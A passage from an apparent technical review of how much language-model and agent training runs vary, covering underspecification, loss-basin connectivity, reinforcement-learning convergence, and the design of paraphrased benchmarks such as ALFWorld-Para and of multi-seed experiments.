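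To check how stable this procedure was, they trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion weights, five times. Each run used a different random sample from the same pool of documents. This changes more than the training seed usually does, because the runs do not share all their training examples. The rates at which the five models used list comprehensions were within 6 points of one another at step 4,000 and within 4 points at the end of training.

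Differences of that size may be just evaluation noise, and they are little evidence of a real difference between the runs. The margins of error for the five models overlapped throughout. A model typically gives about 300 answers in the paper's main experiments, and with that many, the scores of five identical copies of a model would often spread over 4 to 7 points.

The models were trained on documents and then tested on writing code, so their agreement shows that unfamiliar input does not always make training runs diverge. But the experiment measured only one stylistic habit in single answers, and it does not show whether five agents would complete a reworded task equally often. Højmark and colleagues also used an earlier version of their training recipe for this check, and they caution against treating it as a calibration of the final one.

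### The experiments side by side

The table separates results on tests that resemble the training data from results on other tests. As far as we can tell from the papers, figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Experiment | Model | Task | Runs per recipe | Tests like the training data | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues | BERT | Judging whether one sentence implies another | 100 | 83.6% to 84.8% | 0% to 66.2% with subject and object swapped |
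| Aissi and colleagues, four formulations | Flan-T5, 78 million weights | Household text game | 5 | 88% ± 4, including differences between formulations | 77% ± 11 on a new formulation |
| Aissi and colleagues, contrastive loss | Flan-T5, 78 million weights | Household text game | 5 | 94% ± 3, including differences between formulations | 92% ± 2 on a new formulation |
| Bui and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, 350 million weights | Twelve language tasks | 10 | ± 0.06 to 16.8 points, depending on the task | – |
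| Bui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Twelve language tasks | 10 | ± 0.09 to 5.2 points, depending on the task | – |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6, 36 billion weights | Greek reasoning questions | 3 | 68.7% to 76.4% | – |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 and 14 billion weights | Machine learning research | 3 | – | 0.910 ± 0.040 and 0.940 ± 0.035 on new tasks |
| Højmark and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, 20 billion weights | Python coding style | 5 | – | Within 4 points after training on documents |

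Model size does not explain the pattern. The 36-billion-weight model varied far more on its ordinary test than BERT did on MNLI, while the 20-billion-weight model gave nearly the same result five times on a test unlike its training material. The rows are hard to compare, however, because the number of runs differs, and a rare failure that would appear in a hundred runs will probably not appear in three.

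None of these experiments retrained a modern language agent many times and tested every run on paraphrases. Kim and colleagues tested on paraphrases but trained only one run of each recipe. Aissi and colleagues trained five runs, but their prompts varied more in layout than in vocabulary, and they report a spread only for models that are small by current standards.

The cost of computing makes larger experiments difficult. Aissi and colleagues used 17,200 GPU hours in total, though none of their models had more than seven billion parameters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each recipe to detect their largest effect reliably, but they could not afford that many.

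## Why equal scores on the training wording leave other wordings open

Agents can score alike on the original wording because the reward depends on an episode's outcome, and different readings of an instruction can produce the same outcome. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem underspecification, which occurs when a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

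### Two rules that earn the same reward

Suppose a team trains a household agent on instructions that always name objects exactly as the simulator does. One instruction is "put a mug on the desk", and the room contains a mug, a pen, a lamp, a book and a plate. The agent could learn to look for an object whose name matches the noun in the instruction, or to work out which object the instruction means and look for that. It takes the mug and earns the same reward under either rule. If this is true of every training instruction, training doesn't favour either rule, and tests on the training wording can't show which one the agent follows.

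Now the team changes the instruction to "put a cup on the desk". An agent that works out the meaning still takes the mug, but an agent that matches names finds nothing called "cup". If it then picks one of the five objects at random, it succeeds 20% of the time. If some training instructions had said "cup", the two rules would have led to different rewards, at least for that word. Real networks are unlikely to follow either rule so neatly, and may match names for some nouns but not others.

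To measure underspecification in classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of BERT with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on MNLI, the sentence-pair task that McCoy and colleagues used. The 100 classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test, but their ranking on that test barely correlated with their ranking on HANS (0.07, 95% interval −0.14 to 0.27). The correlation was higher, about 0.4, between the ordinary test and a test on sentences with spelling errors. Results on most of the unusual tests also correlated weakly with one another, so an agent that handles reordered prompts may still fail on synonyms.

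The evidence for underspecification is strong in classifiers, and D'Amour and colleagues found it in medical imaging, hospital records and language. There is much less evidence for language agents on paraphrased tasks. Underspecification also explains only why different solutions are possible. All runs of a recipe could still end up with the same solution, because the base model and training settings make some solutions easier to reach than others.

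### A low average or a wide spread

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data rewards the wrong rule. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped it score well in training, so training would have favored using them in every run. Structural failure gives all the models the same defect and lowers their average performance, whereas underspecification allows them to differ.

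Suppose household agents that work out the meaning solve 90% of the paraphrased tasks, those that match names solve 20%, and a share $q$ of runs produces name matchers. The recipe's average success rate is then $90 - 70q$ percent, and the standard deviation between runs is $70\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ percentage points.

| Runs that produce a name matcher | Average on paraphrases | Standard deviation between runs |
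|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 points |
| 10% | 83% | 21 points |
| 50% | 55% | 35 points |
| All | 20% | 0 points |

A recipe can therefore have a good average and still occasionally produce a bad agent, or it can produce a bad agent every time, as McCoy's recipe nearly did on passive sentences. A large paraphrase gap in one trained agent is compatible with every row except the first.

### Separate basins

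Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated why runs of the same recipe would settle on different rules. They studied the loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the right ones. Every setting of the weights has a loss, so we can picture a landscape where position represents the weights and height represents the loss. Training moves downhill, and a basin is a low region where it can end.

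To check whether two models share a basin, researchers blend their weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ in varying proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from model B to model A. The models are linearly connected if the loss on that line never rises above the average of their two losses, weighted by the same $\alpha$. Any excess is a barrier. For example, if both models have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3.

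Juneja and colleagues did this for every pair among McCoy's 100 copies of BERT, measuring the loss on ordinary MNLI examples. The copies fell into two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and higher ones between them. The 88 copies in the larger cluster averaged 84.4% on MNLI, and the 12 in the smaller one averaged 83.9%. On the HANS pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one 9.6%. Copies in the smaller cluster relied mostly on shared words, while those in the larger one made more use of syntax but also took syntactic shortcuts.

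The clusters explain only part of the divergence. Scores within the larger cluster still had a standard deviation of 11 points, and cluster membership accounts for about 30% of the variance on those pairs, as calculated from the published figures. BERT copies trained on QQP, the task of recognising duplicate questions, also formed two clusters, but the gap between them was much smaller, with average scores of 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on a test with scrambled questions.

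More training might not have moved the weaker models out of their basin. When Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP runs over time, some models near the border drifted into the larger cluster, but those well inside the smaller one moved closer to its centre. However, curved paths of nearly constant loss connect the basins.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where in the network the copies differ. They took the ten best and the ten worst copies on these HANS pairs and joined the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another. Accuracy on MNLI barely fell when the join was in the first three quarters of the network. When the join was later, accuracy fell considerably if one copy came from the best ten and the other from the worst ten, but barely fell if both came from the same group.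 The copies had apparently learned similar representations of the sentences but used them differently.

### Whether stronger pretraining brings runs together

Some evidence suggests that better pretraining makes runs converge. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among its fine-tuned copies, which also did better on the HANS pairs, but the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT copies. Training BERT's new classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network also removed most of the clustering, perhaps because every run then started fine-tuning from nearly the same weights.

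The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for linear connectivity. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights, which suggests wider basins. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) took the same base models and separately trained a LoRA and a fixed vector that is added to a layer's output for every input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, the two methods shifted the models' internal states in related directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.06 for a LoRA with random weights.

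In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network, changed one copy's weights slightly and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. Pretrained networks were far less sensitive to the change than networks with random weights, but longer pretraining sometimes made language models more sensitive. On two tasks, including RTE, copies of a BERT model pretrained for two million steps ended up with higher barriers between them than copies of the same model saved after 20,000 or 200,000 steps. The researchers saw a similar effect when fine-tuning OLMo, a larger language model, on maths problems. They suspect overfitting to the pretraining data but did not establish the cause.

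Starting from a pretrained model therefore helps, but more pretraining may not help further. None of these experiments tested agents on reworded tasks. Even linear connectivity between two models would not show that they handle rewording equally well, because connected models can still answer the same question differently.

### Early luck in reinforcement learning

Because each reinforcement learning run generates its own training examples, a chance difference at the start can grow. Something similar happens when someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding one red and one blue ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a value that differs each time and depends most on the first few draws.

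*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares training with GRPO to this process, known as a Pólya urn. GRPO samples several answers to a problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If two answers are equally correct but one is sampled more often by chance, that answer gets more reinforcement and becomes more likely to be sampled again. The reward doesn't correct this imbalance, because both answers are right. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) derives a similar result from an equation for how the probabilities change. Sampling noise, which is greater in small batches, makes the model drift among correct solutions until it settles on one or a few. An agent could similarly drift between matching names and working out meanings, since both earn full reward on the original wording.

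Experiments confirm that reinforcement learning can make a model settle on one solution. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million weights on maths solutions in several formats, then trained them with PPO on school maths problems. Usually within one pass over the problems, the models came to write almost everything in a single format. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, and settled on the second. Another model, which had seen twice as much of the first format in pretraining, started from similar shares but settled on the first format and finished with lower accuracy.

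That experiment varied the pretraining data, so it does not show that different seeds lead to different formats. If every run settles on the same format, reinforcement learning will reduce the spread between runs. A model also does not have to settle on one strategy for everything. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from pretraining for different problems.

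In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) used PPO to train small networks that decide how to split up a problem for a language model. Results differed most between seeds on problems harder than those in training. One possible explanation they give is that chance differences in the first trajectories committed the networks to different strategies, and that PPO cannot go back to earlier successes. They did not test this, and they also suggest that the learning rate or noise in their simulation may be responsible. The feedback loop follows from how the algorithms work, but its contribution to divergence on paraphrases is still a conjecture.

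### Lost meanings and memorised commands

Fine-tuning can also make an agent worse at understanding words it handled well before. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) studied agents with two parts. A pretrained language model, the encoder, turned the text into lists of numbers, and a smaller network used them to choose an action. The encoder stayed frozen in some agents and was trained on rewards along with the smaller network in others. The researchers trained each agent five times on household games like those Aissi and colleagues used, and three times on the adventure game *Zork 1*.

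They then reworded the games, either with a paraphrasing program or by replacing words with synonyms and broader terms. Agents with a frozen RoBERTa encoder kept roughly their original scores with both kinds of rewording. The fine-tuned agent did worse on the reworded *Zork 1* than on the original. Its representation of "bloody axe" had moved towards that of "kitchen", because the two appear together in a situation that earns a reward. That association is useful in *Zork 1* but misleading elsewhere.

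The fine-tuned agents also scored lower in training, so this comparison is not a clean example of agents with equal scores on the original wording. Freezing the encoder is not a complete remedy either. On household games with new vocabulary, the frozen RoBERTa agents fell from 0.70 ± 0.05 to 0.53 ± 0.06, while agents with another frozen encoder, ALBERT, fell only from 0.66 to 0.65. Agents whose encoder turned each text into arbitrary numbers unrelated to its meaning fell from 0.58 ± 0.06 to 0.15 ± 0.03. The ± figures are presumably standard deviations over the five runs. If so, the spread between runs barely grew for the RoBERTa agents and shrank for the agents with arbitrary numbers, even though both averages dropped sharply.

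More recent agents show a related weakness. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents trained to imitate recorded trajectories. They replaced the action names in 16 environments with synonyms or meaningless symbols, but kept the description of what each action does. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the score of one trained agent, AgentLM-14B, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and to 3.1 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46 with the original names and more than 50 with either set of new ones.

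The results suggest that agents learn both semantics and interfaces to some extent. In ALFWorld, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46 to 51 with the original action names. With renamed actions, the untrained model scored 47 and 52, while the trained model scored 36.5 and 37.5. In SciWorld, which simulates science experiments, training added 26 points with the original names, and 9 to 12 of those points remained after the renaming.

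Gu and colleagues tested different models but did not repeat any model's training, so their results measure the size of the drop, not the spread between runs. A drop of this kind lowers the average score, but it adds to the spread only if some runs lose more than others, which neither study establishes.

### Small errors over many steps

An agent chooses many actions in a row, so a small weakness can cause a large drop in its success rate. If a task takes $n$ steps, all of which must be right, and the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of success is $p^n$. With 20 steps, 99% accuracy per step gives 82% success, and 95% gives 36%.

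The same arithmetic can widen the gap between two agents. Suppose one gets 99.9% of steps right on the original wording and the other gets 99.8%. They complete 98% and 96% of their tasks, so their scores are nearly equal. If their accuracy per step on the paraphrased version is 99% and 95%, they complete 82% and 36%. A four-point difference per step becomes a 46-point difference per task. Compounding cannot fully explain why runs diverge, since the BERT classifiers gave only one answer per question and still diverged.

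The calculation assumes that the agent is equally accurate at every step and that errors at different steps are independent. Rewording probably breaks the independence assumption, because an unfamiliar noun in the goal stays for the whole episode. Errors may then cluster in certain episodes, which raises the success rate for a given accuracy per step. In the extreme case, an agent with 95% accuracy per step gets every step wrong in 5% of episodes and every step right in the rest, so it succeeds 95% of the time.

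An agent's success rate also depends on how often it recovers from errors. If it notices and repairs a share $r$ of them, its effective accuracy per step is $p + (1-p)r$. An agent with 95% accuracy that repairs 80% of its errors therefore has an effective accuracy of 99%, which raises its success rate over 20 steps from 36% to 82%. Recovery requires spare steps and mistakes that can be undone. In *Machine of Death*, one wrong choice could rule out every good ending. In ALFWorld, a rejected command usually uses up only a step, but some of the agents that Gu and colleagues tested kept typing "go to" after the simulator had repeatedly rejected the command as invalid. Extra steps don't help an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake.

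Compounding can also hide differences between runs. Two agents that get 80% and 70% of steps right on the paraphrased version would complete 1.2% and 0.1% of 20-step tasks. Their scores would look almost identical, although one agent makes 50% more errors than the other.

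## Building a paraphrased test that changes only the wording

A paraphrased test should change only the wording of a task, so that any drop in the score comes from the wording. This is easy to get wrong, because a new word can refer to a different object or spell out a step that the original left implicit. Kim and colleagues documented such problems in detail when they built ALFWorld-Para, the reworded version of the household simulator ALFWorld.

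### Choosing what to reword

A test supports conclusions only about the kind of text it changes. Kim and colleagues reworded only the goal instruction, Aissi and colleagues rearranged the prompt, and Gu and colleagues renamed the actions.

The builder also has to decide whether to use the new wording everywhere or only in some of the text the agent sees. If "mug" becomes "tumbler" in the goal, the observations and the list of commands, an agent can still succeed by matching names. If "tumbler" appears only in the goal, the agent has to work out that it means the mug on the shelf. Users write the goal and rarely control the rest, so rewording the goal alone comes closest to ordinary use.

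The instruction must also matter to the task. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, checked this with models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and an instruction. They gave each model the instruction for a different task in the same scene. On one set of tasks, a model called OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the right object 96% of the time, because it could infer the task from the scene. On another set, LIBERO-Goal, it never succeeded with the wrong instruction. Almost any model would look robust on a paraphrased version of the first set.

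### How ALFWorld-Para works

Kim and colleagues replaced the object names in each of ALFWorld's twelve goal templates with placeholders and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reword the rest of the sentence. Separately, the same model proposed new names for the objects and furniture. A program then inserted these names into the reworded templates, using the grammatical form each sentence needed.

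The generation prompts prohibited rewordings that added a goal, changed the number of objects or named an appliance, so "heat" could become "warm" but not "microwave". A language model with separate instructions then rejected candidates that broke these rules or sounded unnatural.

The table shows the eleven basic types, applied to "put a book in sidetable".

| Part reworded | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
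| Action | Added word | directly put a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Synonym | set a book in the sidetable |
| Action | Two joined clauses | grasp a book and put it in the sidetable |
| Action | Subordinate clause | having found a book, put it in the sidetable |
| Action | Statement of need | I want a book inside the sidetable |
| Action | Polite request | could you put a book in the sidetable? |
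| Action | Request for permission | may I get a book moved into the sidetable? |
| Action | Question | is the book in the sidetable yet? |
| Action | Hint | the sidetable is currently missing a book |
| Object | Added word | put a hardcover book in the accent side table |
| Object | Synonym | put a novel in the end table |

Combining each of the nine action types with each of the two object types gives 18 more, for a total of 29 types, so the 226 instructions become 6,554 items. Each item keeps the identifier of the original task, so the simulator runs the same task under the same rules. Because the test varies actions and objects separately, it can show which of them causes a drop in performance.

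### Most of the drop comes from object synonyms

Success rates on ALFWorld-Para were 21% to 52% lower than each model's score on the original wording. The smallest drop was for Mistral-Small-3, a 24-billion-parameter model that Kim and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning it for the task. Agents trained by reinforcement learning lost 32% to 52%.

| Agent | Original wording | Action reworded, object names kept | Word added to object names | Object synonyms | All 29 types |
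|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3, prompted | 80.7% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% | 63.8% |
| GiGPO, 7 billion weights | 95.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% | 61.8% |
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion weights | 84.4% | 78.3% | 67.2% | 18.2% | 53.8% |
| StraTA, 1.5 billion weights | 91.6% | 84.4% | 71.3% | 7.0% | 53.2% |

The last column depends on the mix of types. Object synonyms appear in 10 of the 29. Without them, the larger GiGPO agent would average about 88%, and its paraphrase gap would be 8 points instead of 34. In LIBERO-Para, the robot benchmark that ALFWorld-Para was modeled on, 79% of the 4,092 items reword an object reference, alone or together with the action, according to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Averages from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

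An average can also hide a difference between agents. The two smaller agents in the table score within a point of each other overall, but GiGPO is 11 points ahead on synonyms and StraTA is 6 points ahead when the object names stay the same. Their training algorithms differ, so this comparison is not direct evidence about repeated runs of one recipe, but two such runs could differ in the same way without a single average showing it.

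Kim and colleagues then tested why synonyms cause so much trouble. They gave each model the simulator's full list of 82 names and asked which one a substitute such as "novel" referred to. Models with seven billion weights chose correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing. Reinforcement learning hardly changed this result, so the agents had not lost the ability to tell what the words meant.

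During the task, however, they often failed to use that knowledge. Kim and colleagues looked at the steps at which the target object was in view and the agent had not yet taken it. With the original names, the fine-tuned agents took it at more than 90% of those steps. With synonyms, the figure was only 20% to 56%. (An agent that stands in front of the object for many steps lowers this figure a lot, so it is not the share of episodes in which the agent finds and takes the object.)

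The quiz shows the model every possible name at once, but in the room it sees only what it has uncovered so far. When an agent told to fetch a novel finds a book, something called "novel" could still be in the next drawer. Kim and colleagues wrote a program that estimates when the agent has searched enough, then replaces the synonym in the instruction with the closest name seen so far. With this program and the same weights, the larger GiGPO agent's success on synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6%. This is good evidence that connecting the name to the object was a large part of the problem.

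The agents all had very low success rates on synonyms, but the share of steps at which they took the object varied widely between algorithms. Success rates this close to zero cannot differ much, so a test meant to reveal differences between training runs needs some rewordings of intermediate difficulty. Questions and hints may work, because the trained agents' scores varied more on those than on other rewordings of the action.

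The same types of paraphrase will not be hard for every model or on every test. Kim and colleagues built a similar test from ScienceWorld, a simulator of science experiments. Synonyms lowered the average score of four agents from 50.9 to 29.9, but questions and hints lowered it by less than a point. ScienceWorld instructions run to several sentences, and the sentences left unchanged still describe the task. Li and colleagues found that restructured sentences lowered the original OpenVLA robot model's performance by 48 points, while word substitutions that kept the object names lowered it by only 15. Test builders cannot know in advance which type will matter most, which is a reason to include several and report them separately.

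### A study in which rewording hardly mattered

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect in *From History to State*. They trained agents that receive only a short prompt at each step, however long the episode lasts. The prompt contains the current observation, the previous step and a summary that an ordinary program keeps up to date. In ALFWorld, this summary includes the target object, its destination and the places already searched.

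GPT-5.4 paraphrased every test instruction once. Success in ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms fell from 89.6% to 89.1%, a difference of less than one game out of 134. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, it fell 4.6 points, from 76.8% to 72.2%.

The kind of paraphrase could explain much of the contrast with ALFWorld-Para. Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to preserve words that state a constraint, such as attributes, sizes, quantities and prices. They do not say whether this included household object names, but if the paraphrases kept those names, the test left out the kind of change that caused most of the drop in ALFWorld-Para. Li and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they tested a single robot model. Paraphrases that kept every object name lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal, while LIBERO-Para's paraphrases lowered it by about 33.

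The kind of paraphrase may not fully explain the difference in results. Even with the object names unchanged, the larger GiGPO agent lost 6.6 points on ALFWorld-Para, although that average includes questions and hints. Xie and colleagues reworded only the instruction shown to the model, and the program that writes the summary still read the original. A model that didn't understand the new instruction could therefore find the target and destination, in their original wording, a few lines further down.

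A deployed program would have to read the user's own words. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a program that checked each request against a record of the steps already done. When the phrasing was unfamiliar, the program sometimes reported that a step was finished or blocked when it was still due, and the agent followed the report and skipped the step.

The effect of rewording probably also depends on the environment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that rewording does less harm where only a few sequences of actions are valid, because an agent that only loosely understands the instruction will still find one of them. That might be why rewording hurt performance more on WebShop, where the agent writes its own search queries, than on ALFWorld.

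Testing the same agent under four conditions would separate the two main explanations. The tests would combine original or replaced object names with a summary program that reads either the original instruction or the paraphrase. Xie and colleagues did not replace object names with synonyms or have the program read the paraphrase. Their result shows that one system handled mild rewording, which does not contradict the large drops on ALFWorld-Para.

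### Checking that the task is still the same

A paraphrase can be unfair even when the success condition stays fixed, because the simulator still rewards the original task if the new words describe a different one. Whether "cup" can replace "mug" depends on the environment. In ALFWorld they are separate objects, so if the paraphrase changes "mug" to "cup", an agent that fetches a cup has followed the instruction but still fails.

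Simple programs can catch some paraphrasing errors. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes an automatic check that the numbers in a paraphrased maths problem match those in the original. For an agent, a similar program could check that counts match and reject any new name that already belongs to another object in the simulator.

Meaning is harder to check automatically. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that language models often accept paraphrases that have become very long or read like riddles. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, checked each paraphrase with three different models and discarded it if any model rejected it. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, people rejected 25, and the models caught 24 of those. The models also rejected 17 of the 185 that people had accepted, about 9%. A strict filter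 like this can make a test easier if the valid paraphrases it removes are the unusual ones.

People therefore need to read a sample. For ALFWorld-Para, three annotators compared 328 paraphrases with their originals before any agent had taken the test. All three agreed on 289. The researchers settled the other 39 and counted 319 of the 328 (97.3%) as equivalent.

All nine failures came from changed object names. Eight of the new names were ambiguous, and the ninth, "tine" for "fork", named only a part of the object. The flagged substitutes included "saucepan" for "pot", which could be confused with the simulator's "pan". Since the sample covered all 29 types equally, about 113 of its items contained synonyms, and about 8% of those failed. Faulty items at that rate could explain only a small part of the larger GiGPO agent's 77-point drop from unchanged names to synonyms.

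The list also included "love apple" for tomato and "cackleberry" for egg, genuine but archaic names that Kim and colleagues deliberately kept. An agent that fails on "cackleberry" may simply not know the word, and many English speakers wouldn't either. Such items belong in a separate group, so that failures on rare vocabulary aren't counted as failures on ordinary rewording.

Some accepted paraphrases are not quite equivalent to the original. The instructions for generating synonyms allowed narrower names, such as "gala" for apple, but the simulator doesn't specify an apple's variety. The paraphrase "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" could be a request or a question. Paraphrases can also make a task easier. Changing "put a hot apple in the fridge" to "heat an apple and put it in the fridge" keeps the goal but states the first step.

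The number of paraphrases that pass review depends heavily on how strict the readers are. A researcher on Li and colleagues' team checked 240 paraphrases that a language model had approved and judged that 78 of them, nearly a third, changed the task. The researcher asked whether a robot that did exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. The team then recalculated the drop in performance from paraphrasing using only the items that passed this check, and every estimate stayed within its original margin of error. Anyone building a paraphrased test can repeat this calculation to check whether the drop depends on the doubtful items.

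Builders who want to know how an agent handles ambiguous requests should test that separately. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* includes requests that could refer to either of two steps, and the agent passes if it does neither.

### How many wordings a task needs

Results from one paraphrase may not hold for others. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked models to sort 4,000 news items and answer in a strict format. Qwen2.5-7B gave a valid answer 50.3% of the time with the basic prompt, and 0.7%, 58.0% and 8.1% of the time with three paraphrases of it. A researcher who had tried only the second paraphrase would have concluded that rewording helps.

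The number of news items doesn't solve this problem, because every item used the same few prompts. If wordings shift a model's score by random amounts with standard deviation $s$, then averaging over $k$ wordings leaves a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

however many tasks there are. For Qwen2.5-7B, $s$ is about 31 points, so the average over three paraphrases still has a standard error of about 18.

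The uncertainty shrinks when each task has its own paraphrases, because wordings that happen to help or hurt performance tend to cancel out. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used five paraphrases of every benchmark question. Average accuracy across its models was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase, although individual models' accuracy changed.

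ALFWorld-Para has one paraphrase of each type per instruction, but many of them reuse the same names or sentence patterns. Its synonym items contain 4,520 substituted names, drawn from at most 111 different ones, so a single odd name can affect dozens of items. When planning a test, counting distinct names and sentence patterns is more useful than counting finished instructions. Jeung and colleagues left out any case with fewer than five valid paraphrases.

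### Separate sets for development and testing

A team needs a development set of paraphrases for finding faulty items, adjusting prompts and comparing settings. The test set stays unused until all these choices are final, because a team that keeps checking it will gradually make choices that happen to suit its particular wordings.

Each name and sentence pattern should appear in either the training set or the test set, but not both. If finished items are divided at random, "novel" may replace "book" in both sets, and the test set then no longer measures how the agent handles a new name. The test set is more independent if a different model writes it or, better, if people do. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, switching among the paraphrases already in use barely changed the results, but new paraphrases from another model lowered the scores of the agents that relied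 on the checking program.

The two sets may also differ in difficulty, which can be checked by running the original model on both. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on one set of phrasings and held out another, made up mostly of polite requests and conversational openings. Before this training, the model scored 57.6% on the held-out phrasings and 47.6% on the others, so the held-out ones were easier to begin with. Afterward it scored 83.6% on both, a gain of 26 points on the held-out phrasings and 36 on the familiar ones. The final scores alone would have suggested that the improvement transferred fully.

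Once the test set is final, researchers must test every training run on the same items. Suppose two identical copies of the larger GiGPO agent were tested, one on ALFWorld-Para's usual mix and the other on a random selection in which half the items happened to contain synonyms. The first would score about 62% and the second about 50%, and the 12-point gap would look like a difference between training runs. A fixed list of each item's room, exact wording and paraphrase type prevents this. It also lets researchers compare two runs item by item.

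Li and colleagues used the same 250 starting positions throughout and repeated the training once with a new seed. Paraphrasing changed the scores of the two models trained on varied instructions by +2.0 and −2.0 points, while the two models trained only on the original instructions lost 32.0 and 36.8 points. The benefit of varied instructions is far larger than the difference between seeds here, although each type of model was trained only twice.

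## Deciding how many training runs to make and what to vary between them

A fixed paraphrased test lets a team compare trained models fairly, but how many models to train and what to vary between them depend on the claim the team wants to make. A team that will retrain its agent on the same data with the same settings needs to know how much its results vary by chance, so only the random seed should change. The claim that one algorithm produces more robust agents than another is broader. Other people will use the algorithm with different training tasks and settings, so the data and settings should change too.

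### What to change between runs

A new seed usually changes the adapter's starting weights and the data order together, but not the data itself. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) varied the seed this way across five fine-tuning runs per condition.

Bouthillier and colleagues argue in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* for varying as many sources of randomness as possible between runs. On five tasks, including two with BERT, they changed one source at a time and trained 200 models for each. Drawing a new sample of the data changed the scores most. New starting weights usually caused less than half as much variance. Changing the data order and repeating the automatic hyperparameter search each caused about as much variance as new starting weights.

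Their main argument concerns what happens to an average when something stays fixed. If every run uses the same sample of training tasks, and that sample happens to suit the recipe, all the runs score too high together, and averaging more of them doesn't remove the error. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single run's score and $\rho$ the correlation between runs that share the fixed conditions. The variance of the average over $k$ runs is then

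$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second does not. With $\sigma$ = 8 points and $\rho$ = 0.25, the standard error cannot fall below 4 points, the value four fully independent runs would give. In the experiments of Bouthillier and colleagues, changing only the starting weights was never equivalent to more than about two fully independent runs, even with 100 models. Changing everything except the search for settings was equivalent to between 2 and 100, depending on the task. This second approach took 21 hours for 100 models, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search for every model.

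The correlation is a problem only if the claim extends beyond whatever stayed fixed, so a team that will always train on the same tasks can ignore it. Each new data sample in these experiments came with a new test set, and the researchers found that the limited size of the test sets explained most of the resulting variance, so the effect of new training data alone may be much smaller. A paraphrase study can vary the training tasks between runs but should keep the same test.

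Changing one source of randomness at a time is better for finding a cause. If a team suspects that the adapter's starting weights determine whether an agent handles synonyms, it can vary the weights while holding the data order fixed, then vary the data order while holding the weights fixed. The separate variances may not add up to the total, because the sources interact. Isolating a source is harder in reinforcement learning, where different starting weights lead to different actions and so to different training data.

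Evaluation seeds can't replace training seeds in any of these designs. Suppose models from one recipe differ with a standard deviation of 8 points, and repeated tests of the same model differ with a standard deviation of 2. If a team tests one model 25 times, the standard error of the estimate for the recipe is still 8.0 points. If it trains five models and tests each once, the standard error is 3.7. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated each of six combinations of coding agent and language model 52 times. Those 312 runs show a lot about how the existing models behave, but not what retraining them would produce. Several checkpoints from one run are no substitute for training seeds either. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of that run, and counts only separate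 training runs as replications.

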